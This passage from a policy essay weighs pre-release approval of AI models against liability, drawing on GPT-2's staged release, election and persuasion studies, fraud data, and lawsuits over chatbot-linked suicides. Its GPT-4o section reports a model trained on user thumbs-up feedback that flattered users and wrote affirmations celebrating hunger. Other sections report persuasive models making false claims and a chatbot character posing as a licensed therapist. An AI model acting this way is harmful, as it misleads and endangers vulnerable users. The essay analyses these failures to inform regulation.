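4. If the model passes, the regulator sets conditions for its release and for safety measures afterwards.

Salvador acknowledges that it would be hard to write a complete list of requirements or to design experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. These problems are serious because an incomplete list or a poor experiment lowers *d*. A developer might also use a model internally without permission, and a threshold based on computing power might cover many harmless models.

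Belfield would introduce controls gradually. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval. At release, a regulator with doubts about a model could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. This flexibility matters because a false alarm does much less harm if it adds two weeks of testing than if it keeps a sound model off the market. To enforce the system, governments could deny advanced chips to companies that refused to take part. Mark and Scher also draw on nuclear regulation, under which a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it.

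In 2026, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws. Pairing a duty of care with a power to block resembles the joint use of liability and regulation that Shavell recommended.

Another bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, is much harsher. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on "advanced" AI. The head of the department would decide what counts as advanced, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. On 4 December, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its own proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention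 Act*. It would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed the AI systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any law of this kind might face constitutional objections.

### What drug and aircraft approval teach

In 1937 an American company could sell a new drug without showing that it was safe. S.E. Massengill's laboratory checked a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, for flavour, appearance and smell, and the company shipped 633 crates, mainly for children. As Salvador recounts, the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the drug, but more than 100 people died.

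Few cases for a check before sale are as clear as this one. A basic toxicity test would have cost little and would almost certainly have found the poison. The recall could retrieve the remaining bottles, but it could not undo the harm to people who had already drunk from the others.

A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling new drugs, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse. The drug thalidomide later caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, where the FDA official Frances Kelsey had rejected the application to sell it. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required clinical trials of both safety and effectiveness.

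Harm from wrongly delaying a product is harder to trace than harm from wrongly approving one. If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, the victims and their families know what happened. If it delays a good one, some patients the drug would have helped suffer or die, but usually nobody can identify them. Officials therefore risk more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one, and may give *D* too little weight. A regulator of language models would have the same incentive. A cyberattack that used a newly approved model would make the news, but few people would hear of a hospital that was hacked because it did not yet have a model that could find the security flaws in its software.

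A deadline such as the FDA's original 60 days limits delay but makes it more likely that a dangerous product reaches the market while the regulator is still unsure. This trade-off would probably be worse for language models than for drugs, because a drug trial tests a stated dose for a stated use, and a general-purpose model has no such limits.

Aviation is the favorite example of people who support approval before release. According to Salvador's 2024 report, American commercial aviation has had only two deaths since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. Certification explains only part of this record, since pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also make flying safer. Certification can also fail. The Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing, and two crashes abroad killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

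### Waiting in order to learn

Delay also gives people time to find out how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modeled this with an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come.

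The best policy in this model is gradual adoption, slow at first and faster once people are fairly sure the technology is safe. In one illustration, the initial chance that the technology is disastrous is 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear if one is coming, and half the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. On these assumptions, the estimated chance falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

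In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly. Damage rises with the technology's abilities, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Faster progress also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

These are illustrations, not forecasts; Acemoglu and Lensman say the true values are hugely uncertain. Their model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. If people learn mainly through use, as LeCun argued about cars, they learn less from a long wait. And if rules can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be best.

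The model supports delaying adoption more than it supports checks before release. Acemoglu and Lensman examine a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely but makes high-risk sectors wait. For example, a government could allow a language model in marketing while keeping it out of the power grid. This is fairly close to Howard's idea of regulating uses, and has the same weakness against criminals.

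### Can a regulator judge better than a developer?

Lorica asks who would set the criteria for tests and who would decide whether a model was safe enough. Rost argues that all oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what it oversees. That assumption holds for COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but a court could order disclosure and a statistician could then assess it. Disclosure helps much less with a frontier model, because even someone with full access to its parameters and training records could not explain how it will behave.

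This is a good argument against detailed rules on how to build a model. It is weaker against a requirement to produce evidence, because the regulator does not need to start out knowing more than the developer. Drug companies know more about their products than the FDA does, and the law requires them to run the trials. The regulator still needs enough expertise to recognise a poor test, and it has to compete with rich companies for the few people who have it.

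Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without such staff is more easily captured by the industry. They suggest waiting periods before officials can work for companies they have regulated, rotating staff between roles, and regular reviews that draw on independent experts. They also acknowledge that regulation can strengthen established companies, and propose subsidies to help smaller ones comply. These measures would probably reduce the problem but not remove it.

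### Stronger liability and insurance

If developers are too careless because they expect to pay too little for the harm they cause, a government could make them pay more. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models a choice between two competing technologies and finds that liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. The best policy depends heavily on how large the potential harm is compared with the benefits. This fits the worked example above, in which a check made sense only for the irreversible harm.

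One way to strengthen liability is to change what victims must prove. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. This rule is hard to apply to frontier models because nobody has settled what proper care would be. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American law reserves strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Shavell points out that it also discourages companies from doing too much of a risky activity, whereas a careful company under a negligence rule can do as much as it likes.

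Strict liability doesn't give a company more money to pay with, though. A government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. With $100 billion of cover, a developer worth $50 billion could pay for up to 15% of a $1 trillion harm instead of 5%. But insurance can make the developer more careless, because the insurer pays. Shavell shows that this problem disappears if the insurer can observe how much care its customer takes and set the premium accordingly.

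To insure a language model, an insurer would need to examine the model and the developer's safeguards before release. Compulsory insurance would then amount to a pre-release check by a private company with its own money at stake. This could work quite well for harms that would bankrupt a start-up but not an insurer. For a $1 trillion disaster, the insurer would have much the same problem as the developer, since it could not lose more than it owned.

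## GPT-2 and the fear of machine-written persuasion

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could often continue with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four ways people might misuse this ability: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and automating spam and phishing emails. GPT-2 was the first well-known case of a developer holding back a text model for safety, seven years before Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview.

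On familiar topics such as Brexit, GPT-2 wrote a reasonable passage about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, admitted it might be wrong, and expected that some other researchers could rebuild the model anyway. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Critics thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity.

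### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps, each with a larger model. It looked for misuse between steps, and four outside institutions studied the larger versions. Researchers at one of them, Cornell University, asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility in the Cornell survey (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | no score given |
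| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

GPT-2's last increase in size made its text only slightly more believable, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI reported that in an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked the GPT-2 samples. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

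*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI checked whether anyone was actually trying to misuse GPT-2. Its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found some discussion of misuse, mostly soon after the announcement and from people who understood little about the technology. A few had explicit plans, but nobody seemed to be writing code to carry them out. This monitoring could detect amateurs and perhaps small-time spammers, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it was unlikely to detect government agencies, which don't plan their operations on public forums.

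OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but most of its flags could still be wrong where machine-written text is rare. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of both GPT-2's posts and people's posts. It would flag 95 of GPT-2's posts, but also 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so about five in six flags would be wrong. OpenAI thought that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate to work.

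Meanwhile, withholding the model was becoming less effective. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but could not be aware of every threat.

The critics were largely right about GPT-2 itself, which was probably not good enough to be worth misusing. Solaiman and colleagues noted that getting convincing messages from it consistently was still difficult unless a person checked them. They expected the danger to grow once someone offered text generation through an easy public interface, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2022. A fairer test of the fears of 2019 is what people have done with the much better models available since.

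### AI in the elections of 2024 and 2026

Experts warned before the 2024 US presidential election that AI could flood voters with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). By the available measures, this did not happen. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 known uses of AI in elections worldwide in 2024 and found that half were not deceptive and that the rest would have been cheap to make without AI. Both findings probably miss a good deal of AI-written text, because a false story written by a model looks much like one written by a person.

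AI was more visible before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Researchers who track political advertising had identified 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May and 164 by early September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reported that the count had passed 220 by mid-October and that most of the ads carried no AI disclosure.

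The 164 ads cost just under $80 million. The Wesleyan Media Project estimated that spending on all political ads had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, so the known AI ads accounted for less than 3% of the total. The true share is higher, since the federal government and many states don't require campaigns to label such ads. But the researchers looked mainly for AI images and video in paid advertising, while OpenAI had feared anonymous text.

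A closer match came to light in October 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that OpenAI found Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write stories under their names. The operatives tried to place almost 100 of these stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them. This is the misuse that OpenAI listed first in 2019. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation, which it could not have done if the operatives had used an open-weight model.

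None of this evidence shows whether AI changed any votes. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts also worry that voters who know about fakes will start to doubt what is real, a vaguer harm that can't be measured by counting fakes.

### How persuasive chatbots are in experiments

There is much better evidence on whether a chatbot can change one person's mind. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average conversation moved their ratings by 9.4 points relative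 to a control group, and was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

Larger models were more persuasive, but training with ten times the computing power added only about 1.6 points. What developers did after the initial training often mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than one point, although many people fear this kind of targeting most.

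Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small open-weight model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A check before the small model's release would have missed this increase, because the second model was added later.

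The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and their accuracy fell as a result. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. But the falsehoods don't seem to be why people were persuaded, since telling one model to make things up produced more of them without a significant gain in persuasion. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

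Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared newer models with campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 people. Conversations with a chatbot raised the share who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots had more time to make their case, as they would in a real campaign. In the first experiment, the models never refused to argue for the assigned side.

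Chatbots also beat people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. A model limited to human message length and typing speed only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

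### From one conversation to an election

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about political issues, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

A campaign also has to get people to talk to its chatbot. If 2% of voters do, and each moves by 12.9 points, the average shift across the electorate is about 0.26 points, or about 0.04 if the conversations took place ten months before the vote. These points measure agreement with a policy, and people can change their minds about a policy without changing their vote. Attitudes to candidates may also be harder to move. In another experiment from 2025, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping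 Political Persuasion*).

The main limit on this kind of persuasion is probably voters' attention. The participants were paid volunteers, and those in the 2026 study typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation. Few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much time, and those who would may already support the campaign. Voters also hear from the other side, so if both parties use equally persuasive chatbots, much of the effect may cancel out. A participant in an experiment hears only one advocate and answers the question immediately afterwards.

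These limits are weaker for chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a developer that tilted its model towards one side would already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In a very close election, an effect of even a quarter of a point in the final week might matter.

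### Fraud

The best official figures on AI-assisted fraud are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, and the FBI classed 22,364 of them as related to AI. Reported losses in those cases were $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion total. The FBI had not published such a figure before, so there is no trend to examine.

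The $893 million AI total covers much more than language models. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), scammers use AI to clone voices, forge identity documents, and make fake profiles and videos. Text generators also contribute, but the total doesn't show how much.

The figure is incomplete because the FBI counts a case only if the victim mentions AI, as PPC Land explains, and many victims never find out that a scammer used it. The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for unreported crime and arrived at $6.3 billion, about seven times as much, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The gap mainly shows how uncertain the true total is.

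Even a complete count would not measure marginal risk, because some of these criminals would have stolen the same money without AI. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. Organised criminals in Southeast Asia run most of them and force victims of human trafficking to do the work. These gangs did not need a language model to send convincing messages, because they had captive workers to write them. A model might help them reach more people, or merely replace some of the workers, and the FBI's totals would not distinguish the two.

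### Whether a test could have predicted the harm

OpenAI raised the alarm too early, but the harm it feared was real. People use AI to commit costly fraud, though the share due to text is unknown. Covert influence operations also use language models, but their effects may be impossible to measure because they are spread so thinly and no election can be rerun without AI for comparison.

The Cornell survey was in effect a pre-release check of the full GPT-2, and it was close to a false alarm. It correctly showed that people found the text credible, but no visible wave of misuse followed. A persuasion experiment before release can measure a model's effect on willing participants, but it can't show who will use the model, how many people they will reach, or what else those people will hear.

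It is also unclear what result should stop a release. Current frontier models would probably all prove persuasive, so blocking persuasive models would block nearly all good ones, and people could still cause the same harm with small open-weight models. Watching accounts for covert campaigns, as OpenAI did in the Iranian case, and stopping suspicious payments seem better suited to the problem.

A narrower check could still be worthwhile. Before release, testers could measure how often a model's persuasive writing contains false claims, and whether the model produces arguments more readily for one party than for another. Both tests take fairly little effort, and the developer can correct either problem through further training. GPT-2's staged release was also a reasonable precaution, even though it turned out to be unnecessary, because it delayed a model of modest value by only nine months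 and gave outside researchers time to study it.

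## ChatGPT and harm to its users

A chatbot can harm its user through conversation alone, without anyone intending harm, whereas scams and propaganda require deliberate misuse. The chatbot may agree with a delusion, encourage a rash decision, or respond badly to someone thinking about suicide. By October 2025 more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, so even a rare failure could affect many of them.

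### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

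The fault arose in the second stage of training, in which a model learns from ratings of its own answers. Each rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

As an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the older signals and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 5 on the older signals and 9 with users. If the older signals make up 80% of the rating, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 7.4 to 5.8. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.0 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

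Before launch, the update did generally well on OpenAI's standard question sets, including those on behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly measured whether the model would help malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said it felt slightly off. But no test measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time.

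OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's unease outweighed the good numbers. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The programmer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a software outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. The difference matters for testing because a trial run would have exposed CrowdStrike's fault, whereas the user trial of GPT-4o's update measured how much people liked it, and they did. A larger trial of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

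OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything, because GPT-4o is a closed model.

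Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a launch over behavioural problems, such as unreliability or a bad personality, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

### How many users are in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of the number of users in distress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The table converts its percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users reported in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025). The last two columns give the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards in tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

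| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Possible heavy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

Some people are counted in more than one row, so the rows can't be added to get a total. The counts are also rough. OpenAI warns that signs this rare are hard to detect and that searching for them produces false positives, a problem its GPT-2 detector also had.

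These figures describe who uses ChatGPT, not its effect on them. In any group of 800 million people, many will be suicidal or psychotic in a given week. Some of them probably turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. To find out whether ChatGPT worsens people's mental health, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

A randomised study that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab in 2025 gives partial evidence on whether ChatGPT harms its users. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and the researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants largely chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so the study could not compare having one with having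 none.

The study was also too small to detect the worst harms. If its participants resembled ChatGPT's users in general, one or two of them would have shown signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If ChatGPT made matters worse for one in every 10,000 of the 1.2 million people in the table's first row, that would be 120 people in a week, but no experiment of this size could detect the effect. It could not detect an equally small benefit either, and some people may well be alive because a chatbot persuaded them to call for help.

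The evidence that chatbots cause serious harm currently comes mainly from individual cases. These can be quite persuasive about what a model did wrong, because the transcripts survive, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

### What courts have decided

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had a licence to the company's model.

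In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Character.AI argued that its app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, but Garcia also alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The judge held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from such design defects rather than from ideas expressed in the app. She was also "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output was speech.

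The judge decided only that the case could continue, and in doing so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the case in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), so no jury considered whether the app had caused the death. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, who is sceptical of such suits in general, writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope, or that lawyers may end up destroying the AI industry.

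It is also unclear how the distinction between design and words applies to ChatGPT. A missing age check is plainly part of an app's design. A reply that encourages a delusion consists of words, but those words depend on how the developer trained the model. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI traced the model's flattery to a choice of reward signals, which should support the argument that a model's manner is a design decision.

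The best-known case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. One of their claims is that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Adam died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so OpenAI's quick rollback restored a model much like the one he had used.

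Other families also sued. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen cases by July and that lawyers expected at least 50. Swift thought the litigation could last for years. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families who were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible. Google faces a similar suit over its Gemini chatbot and a 13-year-old girl, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

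Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming that ChatGPT was safe. The states point to encouragement of delusions, dangerous medical advice, failures to discourage suicide, and an age rating of 12 or 13 and over. They also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next without enough safety testing. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

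The states' approach has an advantage over the families' because a family has to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death, whereas a state alleging deception can rely largely on what the company said and knew. States have also won against technology companies before. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors in March 2026. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August.

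### Whether liability is enough

Liability should work better here than it does for fraud or propaganda. The victim's family usually knows which chatbot was involved, and the developer has a record of the conversations. The damages in any one case are also small compared with what OpenAI or Google could pay.

Character.AI's company, a smaller developer, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney. That bid would cover less than 40% of the debts, so anyone with a new claim against the company may recover little. The company mainly blamed the cost of development, though Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, quotes a statement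 that also mentions legal and regulatory "headwinds".

Liability has also been slow. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop teenagers from talking to its chatbots (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*), 20 months after Sewell Setzer's death and a year after his mother sued. The change protected other children but came too late for him. Courts can act faster when the danger comes from one known user. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked within a week or so of the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

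### What a test before launch would have caught

A simple test would very likely have exposed the flattery in the April 2025 update. For example, a tester could ask the model to mark the same weak essay twice, presenting it once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the model gives much higher marks when the essay is the user's, it is flattering the user. Such a test takes very little effort, so it is worth running even when the developer can withdraw a bad update within days.

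Most proposals for approval before release would nonetheless not have covered this update, because they apply to new frontier models and it changed a model that had been public for almost a year. OpenAI had made five major updates in that time. Requiring a regulator to approve each one would delay fixes as well as faulty updates. Requiring the developer to run a standard set of tests before every update and publish the results would work better.

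The table above contains stronger evidence for required tests. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI was still working on better benchmarks for mental distress when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had built them by October, and the August model gave an acceptable answer in only 27% of the difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. After less than two months of work, OpenAI had raised the score to 92%. If the test had existed in the summer, OpenAI could have made much of this improvement before launch.

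These scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the August model did much better in ordinary use than on the test. OpenAI also wrote the test, trained the model and graded the answers with an automated system. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, a smaller but still considerable gain. An outside audit could check whether a model behaves better or only scores better on its developer's test.

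Testers also have to imitate how people use chatbots. Soon after the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations, and that its filters sometimes underrated how serious a message was. A test made up of single questions would miss the first problem. OpenAI has since built a set of long conversations and estimates that its newer models respond reliably in more than 95% of them. It is harder to simulate a relationship that lasts for months, in which the model stores what the user told it and the user gradually withdraws from other people.

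These tests would have been harder to require earlier, because people discovered some of the danger only through use. In May 2025 OpenAI said that even a year before, it had not seen so many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But people already knew of the general risk. According to Garcia's complaint, Google refused in 2021 to let Character.AI's founders, who then worked there, release an earlier chatbot publicly. Google cited its safety and fairness policies, and some employees worried that people would read too much into a chatbot's words. The founders left and launched their own chatbot.

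If that account is right, a voluntary check worked as intended at one company and then failed to protect anyone, because it didn't bind the next company. This is a good reason to make some tests compulsory but a weak one for an approval regime, since the harm builds up one user at a time and developers of closed models can correct it.

### Children and people who need treatment

The case for stricter rules is strongest for children. The law usually respects an adult's choice to spend all evening with a flattering chatbot, but a 14-year-old is less able to judge what the app is doing, and adults may not know that the child uses it. According to the complaint, Sewell Setzer's parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know that he used Character.AI and attributed his problems to social media. The app was rated at the time as suitable for children 12 and over. Commercial incentives add to the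 danger, because a company that earns money from subscriptions or attention benefits when a lonely child keeps talking.

Rules to protect children could require developers to estimate users' ages, forbid romantic role-play with minors, and alert a parent or another adult when a child seems to be in danger. They could also require developers to test with conversations like those teenagers have. Most of these measures apply to the app rather than the model, so they need not delay new models.

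However, age checks may require adults to show identity documents to a chatbot company, and they will wrongly lock some people out. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that chatbots' memories already capture a psychiatric profile of children, and age checks would add more personal information to these records. A child turned away by a large company may find an open-weight model or an obscure app with no safeguards. These drawbacks are reasons to design the rules carefully, and perhaps to prefer a safer version for teenagers over a complete ban.

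One of the chatbot characters Sewell Setzer talked to claimed to be a licensed therapist. A person who falsely claimed this would be breaking the law in most places, and it is hard to see why a company should be free to offer a chatbot that does the same. A company that sells an app as a treatment for depression should also have to show that it works, as the makers of other treatments do.

That requirement, like the FDA's rules for medical devices, would not cover general chatbots. In one recent suit, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the epilepsy medicine that kept their daughter alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A regulator could instead require tests of any chatbot that many people use for medical or emotional advice. It should not require these chatbots to refuse all such conversations, because some users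 have no therapist and a refusal might hurt someone in a crisis.

The pass mark for a required test would be hard to set, because the clinicians OpenAI asked to rate answers to people in distress agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A test could still catch plain failures, such as encouraging someone to stop essential medicine without consulting a doctor, but it would be a poor way to decide what a good therapist should say.

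## Trials of whether models help people make biological weapons

Supporters of checks before release cite biological weapons more often than any other harm, because such a weapon could kill thousands of people before anyone learned that a model had helped to make it, and withdrawing the model would not end an outbreak. Harm to chatbot users, by contrast, builds up gradually. The evidence about biological weapons comes mainly from experiments.

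### How an uplift trial works

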